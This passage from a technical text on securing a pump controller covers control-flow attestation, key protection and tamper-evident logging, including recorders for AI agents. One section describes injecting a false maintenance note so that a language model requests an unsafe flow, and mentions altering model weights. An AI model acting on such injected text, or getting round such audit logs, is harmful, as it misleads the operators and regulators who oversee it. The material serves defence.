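Protecting return addresses is not enough, because attackers can also reuse code without any return instructions, as Checkoway, Davi and colleagues showed in *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns*. A program contains other jumps whose destination it reads from memory, for example when it picks one of several routines to handle a command. Control-flow integrity restricts these jumps to approved destinations. DeTRAP includes a simple version, in which such a call can lead only to the beginning of a function. This prevents an attacker from jumping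 into the middle of a routine to skip its checks. The attacker might still redirect a call from one approved function to another, which could be serious if one opens a valve and the other closes it.

#### Reporting the path to a server

Control-flow integrity works inside the controller and gives the water company no evidence of what happened. Control-flow attestation records the path the program took. A protected part of the chip logs the destination of each jump and adds this log to the attestation it sends to the company's server, which compares the path with those the program allows. In an attack like the one on the voting machine, ordinary attestation would still report the correct program, but the path would show the processor jumping from fragment to fragment.

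The difficulty is the amount of data these methods produce. Armanuzzaman and colleagues report that C-FLAT, an early method, produced 1,527 bytes for 1.2 seconds of running a syringe pump's program. At that rate, a pump controller would generate about 110 megabytes a day. A later method, Blast, produced 257,756 bytes for 38 seconds of running a test program.

Sending a single hash of the whole path would solve the size problem but make the server's work much harder. A loop that runs 20 times with one two-way decision inside has more than a million possible paths, and the server would need to know the hash of every permitted one. The hash also would not show where an attack left the permitted path.

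As a compromise, ENOLA sends a record of which blocks of the program ran, along with two chained authentication codes, one for forward jumps and one for returns. The processor calculates these codes with built-in hardware and keeps them in registers, where a buffer overflow can't reach them. Armanuzzaman and colleagues report that the data sent averages 397 bytes on a standard set of test programs, compared with 21,009 for Blast. The server still has to reconstruct the path, and in the worst case the time this takes can double with each block added to the program.

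Tyler and colleagues instead keep the full path and write it more compactly. Addresses in a small program often begin with the same digits, so the controller records the shared part once and then only the endings. It also uses shorter codes for frequent entries, which the server works out from earlier logs so that the controller doesn't have to. In the best cases, this reduced the logs by 90.1%, and by 99.7% when combined with an earlier method that replaces common sequences of jumps with short symbols. Reductions of this size could make full logs practical for a controller with a slow connection.

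#### Guarding the key

The reports are worthless if a hijacked program can read the key that authenticates them. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) describes VRASED, a hardware monitor designed to prevent this. It tracks the address of the instruction the processor is running and the addresses of the data it reads or writes. Only the attestation program may access the key, and nothing may interrupt that program. If an instruction outside that program tries to read the key, the monitor resets the chip. The reset clears the registers, and other software can't read any memory that still contains traces of the key. The monitor also covers memory access by circuits that bypass the processor.

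The researchers expressed each rule in formal logic and used a program to check it against every state that the monitor's circuits can reach. They then proved that the rules together provide the claimed security. In the process, they found a flaw in an older design called SMART, which relied on the chip disabling interrupts instantly. Disabling them actually takes a short time, during which an attacker could get at the key.

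The proof assumes that the rest of the chip follows its specification, that the compiler translates the program correctly and that nobody physically attacks the hardware. It covers only ordinary attestation, not reports of the path the program took. An attacker who can't read the key could still trigger repeated resets, which would keep the pump controller from controlling the pump.

#### Making sure the report arrives

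A hijacked controller can withhold its log. The company would notice the missing log but wouldn't learn how the attacker got in. Control-flow auditing guarantees delivery by having protected hardware interrupt the program and send the log. In earlier designs, the controller then did nothing else until the server confirmed receipt. A pump's controller would therefore handle no commands while it waited on a slow connection.

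*Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) introduces CARAMEL, which largely removes these pauses. CARAMEL divides the log memory into two parts and has its own communication line. While the hardware sends one part, the program keeps running and fills the other. If the server finds an attack, it can make the controller take a step the company chose beforehand, such as resetting, shutting down or installing an update.

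Lengert and colleagues report that the program gets substantially more of the processor's time, at a modest hardware cost. But the controller still has to wait if both parts fill up before the server replies, so an attacker could eventually stop it by cutting the connection. Letting the program continue without confirmation would keep the water flowing but give up the guarantee.

### Text and weights that act like instructions

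DeTRAP and ENOLA both leave out attacks that change only data. Suppose a buffer overflow changes the pump's limit from 40 to 90 without touching a return address. The program then compares 55 with 90 and forwards the command. Every jump is permitted, so the path looks normal.

A language model has the same weakness on a much larger scale, because nearly everything that determines its behaviour is data. The processor runs a fairly small program that multiplies numbers, and the weights, the system prompt and any text the model retrieves are inputs to that program.

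Suppose the model reads the plant's maintenance notes before it chooses a flow, and an attacker adds a false note that pump 3 now needs 55 litres a minute. If the model acts on the note, it requests 55. Separating code from data does not prevent this, because the attacker has injected no code and the processor has run no instructions from data memory. Control-flow attestation would not help either, since the program performs much the same multiplications for a false note as for a true one. An attacker who alters the weights can change the model's behaviour just as thoroughly, also without changing an instruction.

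A similar separation inside the model would be useful, with the system prompt treated as the program and the notes as data, but the model receives both as one sequence of text. Training can make the model more likely to follow the system prompt than a command hidden in a note, but this can fail. A memory protection unit blocks every forbidden access, regardless of what the attacker writes.

Hardware can still protect the data from changes. After the controller checks its configuration, it can mark that part of memory as neither writable nor executable, so the overflow can no longer change 40 to 90. The machine that runs the model can do the same with the weights and the system prompt. This doesn't work for the maintenance notes, because the model has to read new ones. A signature can confirm a note's origin, but an employee's genuine note may still be wrong.

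Data can also act as code when a program interprets what it reads. If the controller's rules are scripts, anyone who can change a script can make the controller do anything the scripting language allows. The processor can't distinguish this from normal operation, because it is still running an approved interpreter that reads a file. A model that can write scripts and have the controller run them can in effect inject code. The pump's configuration should therefore consist of plain values, such as a maximum flow and a list of permitted actions.

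### What to leave to ordinary code

Because text can influence a model in ways that hardware can't block, the model should only make choices that are safe to get wrong. Everything else belongs in ordinary code that programmers have written and tested and whose signature the controller checks at start-up. For the pump, the division might look like this:

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
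| Choosing a flow below 40 litres a minute | The model | A poor choice wastes water or energy but stays within the limit |
| Deciding whether 55 is allowed | Ordinary code | No text can talk a comparison of two numbers into a different answer |
| Accepting a new limit | Ordinary code, from a signed file | If the model took limits from emails, anyone who could email it could try to set them |
| Writing the audit record | Ordinary code | A misled model could leave out or misdescribe its own request |
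| Choosing a flow when the model fails | Ordinary code | The pump needs a safe setting without the model |
| Explaining an alarm to the operator | The model, next to the raw readings | The operator can compare the explanation with the numbers |

The code that reads the model's commands needs the most care, since the bugs in the sensor and the voting machine were both in routines that read outside data. A command to the pump could always be exactly three bytes, one for the action and two for the value. A routine that copies three bytes and ignores the rest doesn't have to handle variable lengths. If the model produces free text, the machine running the model can translate the text into this format, and the controller rejects anything that doesn't fit.

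A controller that only reads short commands, compares numbers and writes records can have a small program, which is easier to test thoroughly. An attacker may still be able to reuse the code in a small program, since the 16 kilobytes in the voting machine were enough for any computation. A shorter program mainly helps because it is likely to have fewer bugs that would let an attacker start such an attack.

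## Hash-chained logs

An attacker who takes over the pump controller can edit its stored records, for instance to remove the request for 55 litres a minute that the controller refused. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each log entry gets a digest computed from the entry and the previous digest. The newest digest, called the chain head, therefore depends on every entry before it. Anyone outside the controller who has a trustworthy copy of the head can detect a change to any of those entries.

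### A log of four entries

The digest of entry *i* is:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> || m<sub>i</sub>)

This is nearly the same formula as for the registers in measured boot, with m<sub>i</sub> as the entry's text. The chain starts from a fixed value, h<sub>0</sub>, such as all zeros.

Suppose the controller writes the four entries below. An attacker then changes entry 2 to "requested 39, allowed". The table uses invented digests of four hexadecimal digits, while a real SHA-256 digest has 64.

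| Entry | Original text | Original digest | Digest recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05, requested 35, allowed | a3f1 | a3f1 |
| 2 | 14:02:07, requested 55, refused | 7c09 | 5d80 |
| 3 | 14:02:09, requested 38, allowed | e452 | 0b6e |
| 4 | 14:02:11, requested 36, allowed | 19bd | c237 |

An inspector who recalculates the chain finds that the first digest still matches and the other three don't. Entries 3 and 4 have the same text as before, but their digests change because each calculation includes the previous digest. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 would also change every digest from that point on.

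But calculating the digests requires no secret, so an attacker who can rewrite the whole file can replace the last three with 5d80, 0b6e and c237. The file is then a valid chain, and the inspector finds nothing wrong. An ordinary computer could do this in about a second, even for a log with a million entries.

The protection therefore comes from a copy of the head that the attacker can't change. This copy is 32 bytes, however long the log is. If the controller sent 19bd to the company's server at 14:03, the inspector can see that the rewritten log ends in c237 instead. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to find a different log with the original head, which isn't practical.

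The controller also has to write its entries in a fixed format. If an archive later changes 55 to 55.0, the digest no longer matches, even though the meaning is the same. Joining fields without separators can give different entries the same digest, since "pump 1, flow 55" and "pump 15, flow 5" could both become "155". *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids such problems in its log for AI agents by using a standard binary format with strict rules for numbers and field order.

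### What a saved head proves

If the log matches a saved head, the recorded entries have not changed or moved since that head was saved. The match does not prove that the entries are true or that the controller recorded everything. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes the same limit for AI agents' records, where a saved digest can show that a record existed in a particular form by a certain time, but not that it is correct.

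Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta introduced linked digests in 1991 to stop people from backdating documents. A customer sends a document's digest to a timestamping service, which adds it to a chain. According to *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), this work influenced Surety, a commercial service that published its chain head in a newspaper once a week. To backdate a document by a month, a forger would have to change the chain behind several heads already in print.

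A saved head gives only the latest possible time for the entries it covers. The company can also establish the earliest possible time for later entries by having its server send the controller a fresh random number, which the controller records in the log. The controller can't have calculated any later digest before it received that number.

If the pump's log and the saved heads are on the water company's servers, an administrator there may be able to change both. Brömme points out that a log in the operator's own domain may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator. A regulator who may one day investigate the company should therefore receive the heads directly.

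Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their heads on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. They publish one head for each batch of 100 entries. Publishing the heads for 100,000 entries cost $2.30, or about a quarter of a cent per head. At that price, a pump controller could publish one every hour for less than six cents a day. The ledger holds only digests, so the company must store the records elsewhere.

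The less often the controller sends out the head of its chain, the more entries are at risk. If it sends the head every hour on the hour, an attacker who takes over at 14:55 can rewrite the last 55 minutes and produce a chain that agrees with every saved head. A controller with a constant, reliable connection can send each entry as it writes it, but one that connects only once a week needs another way to protect the entries in between.

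### Keys that change with every entry

Adding a message authentication code (MAC) to each entry does not solve this problem, because the controller needs the key to make the tags. An attacker who takes over the controller gets the key and could then alter any entry and calculate new tags for the whole log.

In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed that audit logs should have forward integrity, meaning that someone who steals the current key can't use it to forge earlier records. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) described a full system with this property in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, and published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999. Kelsey wrote that at least two other people had apparently developed the idea independently, in a message quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*.

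The controller changes its key after every entry:

1. When the log starts, the controller generates a random key, K<sub>1</sub>, and sends an encrypted copy to the company's server.
2. For entry *i*, it calculates the chain digest h<sub>i</sub> and a tag, MAC(K<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>i</sub>). It stores both with the entry.
3. It calculates the next key, K<sub>i+1</sub> = H(K<sub>i</sub>).
4. It erases K<sub>i</sub>.

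The server can calculate any later key from K<sub>1</sub>. To get K<sub>1000</sub>, for example, it applies the hash function 999 times. Nobody can calculate an earlier key from a later one, because the function is one-way.

#### A thief at entry 1,000

Suppose a thief takes over the controller just after it has written entry 1,000 and erased K<sub>1000</sub>. The thief finds K<sub>1001</sub> in memory. Changing entry 2 would alter every chain digest from the second on, so the thief would need new tags for entries 2 to 1,000, but the controller has erased all the keys for those tags. For the same reason, the thief can't insert or reorder entries in that part of the log.

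The thief can forge entry 1,001 and everything after it, because each later key is derived from K<sub>1001</sub>. Schneier and Kelsey write at one point that an attacker can't create future entries, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that an attacker can continue the log. They add that an attacker might record a fake break-in hours after the real one, so investigators can't be sure when the controller stopped being trustworthy. The thief can also delete entries from the end, and the remaining tags would still be valid.

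The server has to check all the tags. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that checking the last one is enough, because it covers a digest that depends on the whole log. But the thief could alter entry 2, recalculate the chain and put a valid tag on entry 1,001. Only the old tags on entries 2 to 1,000 would fail. Checking a thousand tags takes a few milliseconds at most.

If the thief breaks in before the controller has erased K<sub>1000</sub>, they can also replace entry 1,000, which may be the entry that shows how they got in. On many computers, new messages wait in a queue before the logging program processes them, and an attacker may be able to remove them from there. A controller should therefore finish steps 2 to 4 for a login attempt before it lets anyone in.

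Erasing a key can be difficult. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can permanently erase its short-term memory. But a pump controller needs its current key after a power cut, so it has to save each new key in memory that keeps its contents without power. Flash storage often writes a new value to a fresh location and leaves the old one in place for a while, where a thief with the chip might find it. A small memory that the controller can overwrite in place would be safer.

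#### Starting the log and reading it

The company's server must have a record that the log exists. Otherwise, an attacker could delete the whole file and claim that the controller never started one. In Schneier and Kelsey's system, the controller sends its first key in a signed message and waits for a signed reply. If no valid reply arrives in time, the controller records the failure and closes the log. Once the server has accepted the first key, it treats the absence of a valid log as a sign of tampering.

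For places without a network, Schneier and Kelsey suggest sending these messages by courier on diskettes. A technician could do the same for a remote pump with a USB stick.

Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt every entry with a separate key, derived from that entry's MAC key and its type. A thief who gets the MAC key at entry 1,000 therefore can't read the earlier entries either. The chain covers the encrypted text, so anyone can recalculate it without seeing the contents. If the pump's manufacturer needs to investigate a fault, the company's server can release the keys for fault entries and withhold those for staff logins. The manufacturer can't use the released keys to forge entries, because the MAC key can't be calculated from the encryption key.

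### MACs and signatures

The server that holds K<sub>1</sub> can check the log, but it can also forge the whole log from the first entry. MACs are therefore enough for the company to detect tampering with its own pump, but not to convince a court that the log is genuine.

Outsiders can check a digital signature on the chain head without being able to forge one. But if the private key stays the same, anyone who steals it can rewrite the log and sign the new head. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) extended the earlier work to public-key methods, so that a verifier doesn't need to be able to create entries. The controller can get forward integrity with signatures by generating a new key pair every hour, signing the new public key with the old private key and then erasing the old private key.

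| Protection | Who can check the log | Who can forge old entries |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with a saved head | Anyone who has the head | Anyone who can also replace the saved head |
| MACs with changing keys | Holders of the first key | Holders of the first key |
| Signatures with one fixed key | Anyone who has the public key | Anyone who steals the private key |
| Signatures with changing keys | Anyone who has the first public key | Anyone who copied an old private key before the controller erased it |

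None of these methods protects against a signer who is dishonest from the start. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a system for recording AI agents' runs, warns that whoever controls the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

Signatures also take more computation. Crosby and Wallach found that signing took 83% of the time their program needed to add an entry. The program handled 1,750 entries a second when it signed the head after each one. They estimated that signing only one head in every 16 would raise this to about 17,000, and each signature would still cover all the entries added since the previous one.

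A pump controller could put a MAC on every entry, which takes very little computation, and sign the head of the chain once an hour so that outsiders can verify it.

### Tree-shaped logs

Suppose the company's central server holds a million entries from 500 pumps, and a regulator who has the current head asks for one entry. With a simple chain, the regulator would need data for every later entry to recalculate the head. Even if the server sent digests instead of full entries, a randomly chosen entry would require about 500,000 digests on average, or 16 megabytes.

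A hash tree, like the one for checking model weights, needs far less data. Its top digest serves as the head. For the four-entry log, the calculation is:

- *a* = H(digest of entry 1 || digest of entry 2)
- *b* = H(digest of entry 3 || digest of entry 4)
- head = H(*a* || *b*)

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 2, it consists of the digest of entry 1 and the value *b*. The regulator hashes entry 2, combines that digest with the digest of entry 1 to get *a*, combines *a* with *b*, and checks whether the result matches the head. The order in which the digests are joined also determines the entry's position.

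Doubling the number of entries adds only one digest to the proof. A proof for one entry in a million needs about 20 digests, because 2<sup>20</sup> is just over a million. With 256-bit hashes, that is about 640 bytes. The regulator doesn't have to see any of the other 999,999 entries.

Crosby and Wallach put a 0 in front of each entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of each pair of digests. Without these prefixes, an attacker could present a pair of digests from inside the tree as an entry.

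#### Showing that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof applies to one head. The regulator also needs a consistency proof, which shows that today's head belongs to the same log as last month's, with new entries added and none of the old ones changed.

Suppose the old head covers three entries and the new one covers seven. The server sends five digests:

1. the combined digest of entries 1 and 2
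2. the digest of entry 3
3. the digest of entry 4
4. the combined digest of entries 5 and 6
5. the digest of entry 7

The regulator calculates the old head from the first two digests, using a fixed filler value for the empty places in the tree, and then calculates the new head from all five. If both results match the heads the regulator already holds, the first three entries are the same in both versions, because both calculations used the same digests for them. If the server had changed entry 2 between the two versions, it could not have found a set of digests that produced both heads.

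#### Measured speeds

Crosby and Wallach tested their program on 80 million log entries, which they made by replaying four million messages from 13 university servers 20 times. The proof for a random entry averaged 3,100 bytes, compared with their estimate of 800 megabytes for a classic hash chain. The proofs were larger than the minimum, partly because each digest came with search information.

| Task | Rate per second |
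|---|---|
| Adding an entry and signing the new head | 1,750 |
| Adding an entry while another processor signs | 10,500 |
| Adding an entry while other processors calculate and sign the heads | 38,000 |
| Making inclusion proofs for recent entries in working memory | 8,600 |
| Making inclusion proofs for entries anywhere on the disk | 32 |
| Making consistency proofs | 10,500 to 18,000 |

The rate for old entries was low because the hard disk had to read data from many places. The 13 servers together produced only about ten messages a second, so even the slowest way of adding entries was far faster than necessary. The tree nearly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 gigabytes to a 14-gigabyte log.

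Bindschaedler and colleagues combine a chain for the order of events with a tree for each batch. Their full system adds a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The delay is much shorter than the 16 milliseconds that Beshane measured when a program waited for storage to confirm a record. A pump controller that handled one command a second would store about 44 megabytes of extra data a day. In tests with artificial workloads, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and gave no false alarms. This result follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the program has no obvious bugs.

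#### Searching and deleting

Crosby and Wallach's tree can show an investigator that a search result is complete, for example that the company has left out none of the commands refused in the past year. The controller flags each refusal, and every node above a flagged entry carries the flag as well. The hashes cover the flags. For a branch without refusals, the server sends only the top digest and its empty flag. If the server tried to hide a refusal, the investigator would see a flagged branch with its contents missing, or the recomputed hash would not match the head. The check covers only refusals that the controller recorded and flagged correctly.

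The same method lets a company delete routine entries and show that it kept the important ones. One test on the four million messages simulated deleting all entries except those from one server. About 2% of the entries remained, and the program could discard 95% of the tree. It had to keep some digests from the deleted parts so that readers could still calculate the head. Auditors should complete any checks that need the old entries before the company deletes them.

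#### Certificate Transparency

Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?* that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses trees of this kind. A certificate states which public key belongs to a website. An attacker who tricks an issuer into certifying the wrong key can impersonate the site. Public logs let the site's owner look for certificates they never requested. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes the system as operating at internet scale, so a water company with 500 pumps is unlikely to reach the method's limits.

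### Two histories of the same pump

A dishonest log server can keep two versions of the log. Suppose it shows the regulator the original, in which the controller refused a request for 55, and shows the insurer the other, in which the controller allowed 39. Each version is a valid chain with its own head and correct proofs, so neither reader can discover the deception alone.

The regulator and the insurer can discover that the server has shown them different logs by comparing heads. After four entries, the regulator's head is 19bd and the insurer's is c237, so they can't have seen the same log. If the regulator's head covers four entries and the insurer's covers seven, they can ask the server for a consistency proof between the two, which it can't provide. The server also can't merge the versions later, because all their subsequent heads will differ. To avoid detection, it has to prevent the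 two readers from comparing heads for as long as they use the log.

The server should sign each head together with the number of entries it covers. Two different signed heads for the same number are then evidence that anyone can check, and the company can't blame the insurer for copying a digest incorrectly. To determine which version is true, the investigators would need other evidence, such as the flow meter's own readings.

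Readers can exchange heads directly, or the company can publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Crosby and Wallach suggest that each controller pass on the signed head as soon as it receives one, before anyone can persuade or force it to cooperate with the server. Auditors can divide the heads among themselves, but at least one honest auditor has to check each head for the system to catch every falsification. Random checks take less work and still catch a server that cheats often. If auditors check one head in ten, a server that falsifies 50 heads has about a 0.5% chance of escaping.

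Controllers can also store each other's heads. In a version that Schneier and Kelsey describe, pump 3 would send its head to pump 7, which would record it in its own log and send its own head back. To rewrite pump 3's earlier history without leaving a contradiction, an attacker would also have to rewrite the logs of pump 7 and every controller that had since exchanged heads with pump 7. This works well against someone who breaks into one pump house. An administrator with access to all 500 controllers could still rewrite all the logs, so at least one head should regularly go to someone outside the company.

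Two people can compare heads over the phone. Schneier and Kelsey suggest reading out a digest of the message that starts a log, shortened to 20 decimal digits, but caution that this gives only moderate protection. A digest that short would not be enough for the regulator and the insurer, because a company that prepares both versions in advance can vary harmless details in each until the shortened heads match. This would take about ten billion attempts, which an ordinary computer could make in a few hours. The regulator and the insurer should therefore read out all 64 hexadecimal digits.

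## Missing, cut-off and false records

An attacker who can't edit a hash-chained log undetected may still be able to make it incomplete or false. They can alter an entry before the controller seals it, cut off the newest entries, restore an old copy of the whole log, or stop the controller from writing an entry at all. They can also give the controller false information, which it then seals as usual. The remaining chain can be valid in all of these cases.

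*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) states that analysts found evidence of log tampering in 72% of attack investigations. The paper takes this figure from a ZDNet news article and doesn't explain how the cases were counted, so it is only a rough guide.

### The moment before sealing

Many audit systems collect entries in working memory and protect them in batches, because sending each entry separately is slow. On the machine that Ahmad and colleagues tested, a USB 3.0 connection carried about 40 times as much data per second in 1-megabyte blocks as in 512-byte blocks. A batch may wait tens of seconds before it is protected, but an attacker who has taken over the machine needs only a few hundred milliseconds to remove their traces, including the unprotected entry that shows how they got in.

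HardLog, which Ahmad and colleagues built, sends the entries to a separate audit device. It defends against a remote attacker who starts with ordinary user access and then exploits an operating system bug to gain full control. The researchers assume that the machine is uncompromised until then, and that the attacker can't break into the audit device or physically touch the equipment. For the pump, this would cover a remote intruder or the model itself, but not a technician who unplugs the device.

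The prototype was a $60 single-board computer with a $60 solid-state drive. It accepts new entries over USB, but the monitored machine can't change or delete old ones. Only the administrator can free up space, through an encrypted connection that ends inside the device. The design also calls for a small power reserve, so that an attacker who cuts the supply can't destroy entries the device has received but not yet stored.

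HardLog treats events differently depending on how useful they are to an attacker. Before a critical event, such as starting a program or changing permissions, the machine waits until the device confirms that it has every entry so far. After a routine event, such as reading a file, the program carries on and the entry reaches the device shortly afterward. The researchers monitored 44 types of request to the operating system and classed 11 as critical.

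The delay for routine entries depends on the size of the buffer that holds them. In the worst case, an entry arrives just after the machine has started sending a full buffer, so it must wait for that transfer and the next one. Each transfer takes about 6 milliseconds with a 1-megabyte buffer. When the researchers ran a program that produced entries as fast as possible, the longest delay in 1,000 runs was under 15 milliseconds with a 1-megabyte buffer and 83 milliseconds with a 10-megabyte buffer.

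Eight common programs ran 6.3% slower on average with HardLog than without any logging. Linux's standard audit system, which doesn't protect its entries from an attacker with full control, slowed them by 9.5%. HardLog's effect varied widely between programs, and the database program Redis ran 48% slower with it.

A pump controller could treat refusals, logins and new limits as critical and send routine flow readings in batches. If it wrote ten evenly spaced entries a second, a delay of 15 milliseconds would expose at most one entry.

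The administrator reads the log over a connection that runs through the monitored machine, so the attacker can still block that connection. The entries are safe in the device, but someone has to recover the machine or visit it to read them.

### Cutting off the newest entries

Many logs with changing keys don't reveal truncation, because the older entries and their tags are still valid after an attacker deletes the newest ones. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a remedy that runs inside the Linux kernel and needs no extra hardware. It computes a message authentication code (MAC) for each entry as soon as the event occurs and then replaces the key.

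Nitro combines all the codes into one running tag:

T<sub>i</sub> = T<sub>i−1</sub> ⊕ MAC(K<sub>i</sub>, m<sub>i</sub>)

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which compares two values bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Suppose a thief takes over after entry 1,000 and wants to remove the last ten entries. The thief finds T<sub>1000</sub> in memory but needs T<sub>990</sub>. Calculating it would require XORing the ten newest codes out of T<sub>1000</sub>, but Nitro has already erased the keys for those codes.

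An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored every tag in readable form next to its entry, so a thief could copy the tag for entry 990 from the disk. Nitro saves tags only occasionally and first encrypts each one with a one-time value that the thief can't recalculate. These saved tags let an auditor work out how far a damaged log is intact. With only the final tag, the auditor would learn that someone had altered the log but not where.

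An empty log's tag is the starting value of zero, which everyone knows, so a thief could delete every record and present an empty log that passes the check. The company's server should therefore reject an empty log from any controller known to have been running.

Zhao and colleagues replayed two attacks from earlier research, 20 times each. In one, they cut the record of the attack short at a random point. Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the entries that were still intact. For this test, it saved a tag after every entry, more often than in normal use.

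Nitro can reveal deletions but not prevent them. In the recommended settings, entries can spend about 1.2 seconds in working memory before they reach the disk, and an attacker with full control can wipe both the memory and the disk. HardLog would preserve most of those entries. Zhao and colleagues see the approaches as complementary, with Nitro sealing each entry immediately and a device like HardLog's storing it soon afterward.

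Zhao and colleagues report 10 to 25 times better performance than existing systems under heavy load and 2 to 10 times better on everyday programs. They measured extra processor time and did not test HardLog, so these figures can't be compared directly with HardLog's 6.3%.

If a log keeps its latest tag in working memory, a crash or power failure erases the tag, and the log then fails its check even though nobody has attacked it. Ahmad and colleagues note that such false alarms are hard to distinguish from real tampering. A pump controller should therefore save its current tag along with its key.

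### Putting back an old log

Suppose an administrator copies the controller's entire storage on Monday, including the log, the running tag and the current key. On Thursday, the controller records that it allowed 55 litres a minute under a limit that the administrator had raised. On Friday, the administrator restores Monday's copy. Every entry in that copy is genuine, and the controller continues from Monday's key with no record of what it allowed on Thursday.

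To detect this, the controller needs to keep the chain head, or at least the number of entries, somewhere that the administrator can't rewind.

#### Inside the device

Nobody can clear write-once bits, but a controller that set one for each log entry would use them up too quickly. The RP2350 has 98,304 of them, which would last 2 hours and 44 minutes at ten entries a second, or 68 days at one entry a minute. A write-once counter is better suited to rare events, such as new configurations.

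A rewritable hardware counter lasts much longer, and the controller can include its value in each entry. If a thief cuts the log from 1,000 entries back to 990, the counter still reads 1,000. The thief can't replace the missing ten with harmless entries, because the controller has erased the keys for those positions. A single fixed key would let the thief forge them, so the counter works best with changing keys.

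If the controller raises the counter before saving the entry and loses power in between, the log will look as if someone had removed an entry. It is better to save the entry first and, after a restart, accept a log that is one entry ahead of the counter.

Many flash storage chips contain a replay-protected memory block, a small area that can hold the chain head itself. The chip and the controller share a 32-byte secret key, which nobody can read back from the chip. A write works as follows:

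1. The controller sends the new head, the current value of the chip's write counter, and a MAC over both.
2. The chip checks the MAC and confirms that the counter value is current.
3. The chip stores the head and adds 1 to the counter.

If the administrator resends Monday's message on Friday, its MAC is valid but its counter value is out of date, so the chip refuses it. When the controller reads from the chip, it sends a random number, which the chip includes in the MAC on its reply. This prevents an attacker from replaying an old reply.

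The 32-bit counter would last more than 13 years at ten writes a second, although the flash cells may wear out sooner. The shared key is the bigger weakness, because the chip accepts any head with a valid MAC, including one from a hijacked program that can use the key. Someone who steals the device could also try to extract the key with a glitch, as the Berlin researchers did with the Winbond chips.

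#### On a write-once disk

Some memory cards and USB drives accept each block of data only once, so an attacker can't overwrite or delete existing data. A 32-gigabyte drive could hold about two years of 512-byte entries at one a second, or about 72 days at ten a second. When the drive is full, someone has to replace it, which is inconvenient at a remote pump house.

These drives are also slow, because manufacturers design them for archives. Ahmad and colleagues measured how long a program has to wait while the machine saves everything in its buffer:

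| Storage | 1 megabyte | 10 megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once USB drive | 128 ms | 1,392 ms |
| Write-once memory card | 24 ms | 228 ms |
| HardLog's audit device | 6 ms | 57 ms |

Reading a write-once drive remotely is also unreliable, because the administrator has to get the contents through the controller's operating system, and a compromised system could send a forged log instead. Unlike HardLog's device, the drive has no key to prove where the data came from.

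#### With an outside witness

The simplest option is to store the head with someone else, such as the regulator. If the controller sends it every 60 seconds and writes ten entries a second, up to 600 entries are exposed, or 300 on average. An attacker who can choose when to act will do so just before the next message, when all 600 are exposed. With a plain hash chain, they can rewrite all of them. If the log uses changing keys, they can still delete those 600 entries but can't forge replacements for the ones written before they took over.

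The controller can reduce the risk by sending the head immediately after an important entry, as HardLog waits for critical events. Brömme recommends this for AI agents, with immediate commitments for high-impact events, such as human approvals and privilege changes, and periodic batches for routine messages.

Sending heads more often costs more if the witness is a public blockchain. At the prices that Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated, one head a minute would cost about $3.30 a day on the cheaper type of network they tested and almost $10,000 a day on Ethereum's main network. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. A water company and its regulator can agree on a witness when they install the controller, so they probably don't need a blockchain.

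Someone also has to notice when a head fails to arrive. An operator who wants time to rewrite the log could delay it and blame the network. The regulator can't tell a real outage from a staged one, but it can treat the entries from that period with more suspicion.

### Entries that nobody wrote

If the controller never records an event, the chain shows no gap. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the omission, because only recorded events get numbers. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their recorder's goals for this reason.

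The best protection is to make the recorder unavoidable. If the pump's motor accepts commands only from the controller, and the controller writes a record before it releases each one, the model can't run the pump without leaving an entry. Any other route to the motor, such as a maintenance port, undermines this. The port needs its own record or at least a seal.

Software recorders for AI agents must cover more routes, because an agent can use many tools. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the program that forwards an agent's tool calls inside attested hardware, but they have not built this part. An outsider could then check that the genuine recorder was running instead of relying on the operator's word. A stolen attestation key would defeat the check.

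The controller can also write an entry every minute, even when nothing has happened. An hour without entries then shows that the recorder stopped, but not what happened during that hour.

#### Overload

A recorder can lose entries when events arrive faster than it can store them, even if no one attacks the log. Zhao and colleagues measured these losses on a virtual machine with 36 processor cores. They compared Nitro with QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, and eAudit, a fast logger without tamper protection. They also added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit but did not otherwise redesign it.

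| System | Simulated mail server | Repeated reading and writing | Building the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 94% lost | 98% lost | 31% lost |
| eAudit with added cryptography | 36% | 52% | 10% |
| eAudit | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Nitro | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0% |

Nitro loses less partly because each processor core has its own key and tag, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. Its entries are also much smaller, averaging 24 bytes in the mail server test, compared with 850 for Linux's standard audit system.

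A pump controller that writes ten entries a second would come nowhere near these extreme workloads in normal operation. But an attacker could deliberately cause the overload by sending thousands of harmless requests and hiding the important one among them. Nitro computes the MAC before it stores the entry, so a lost entry would probably also make the log fail its check, and the auditor might mistake overload for tampering.

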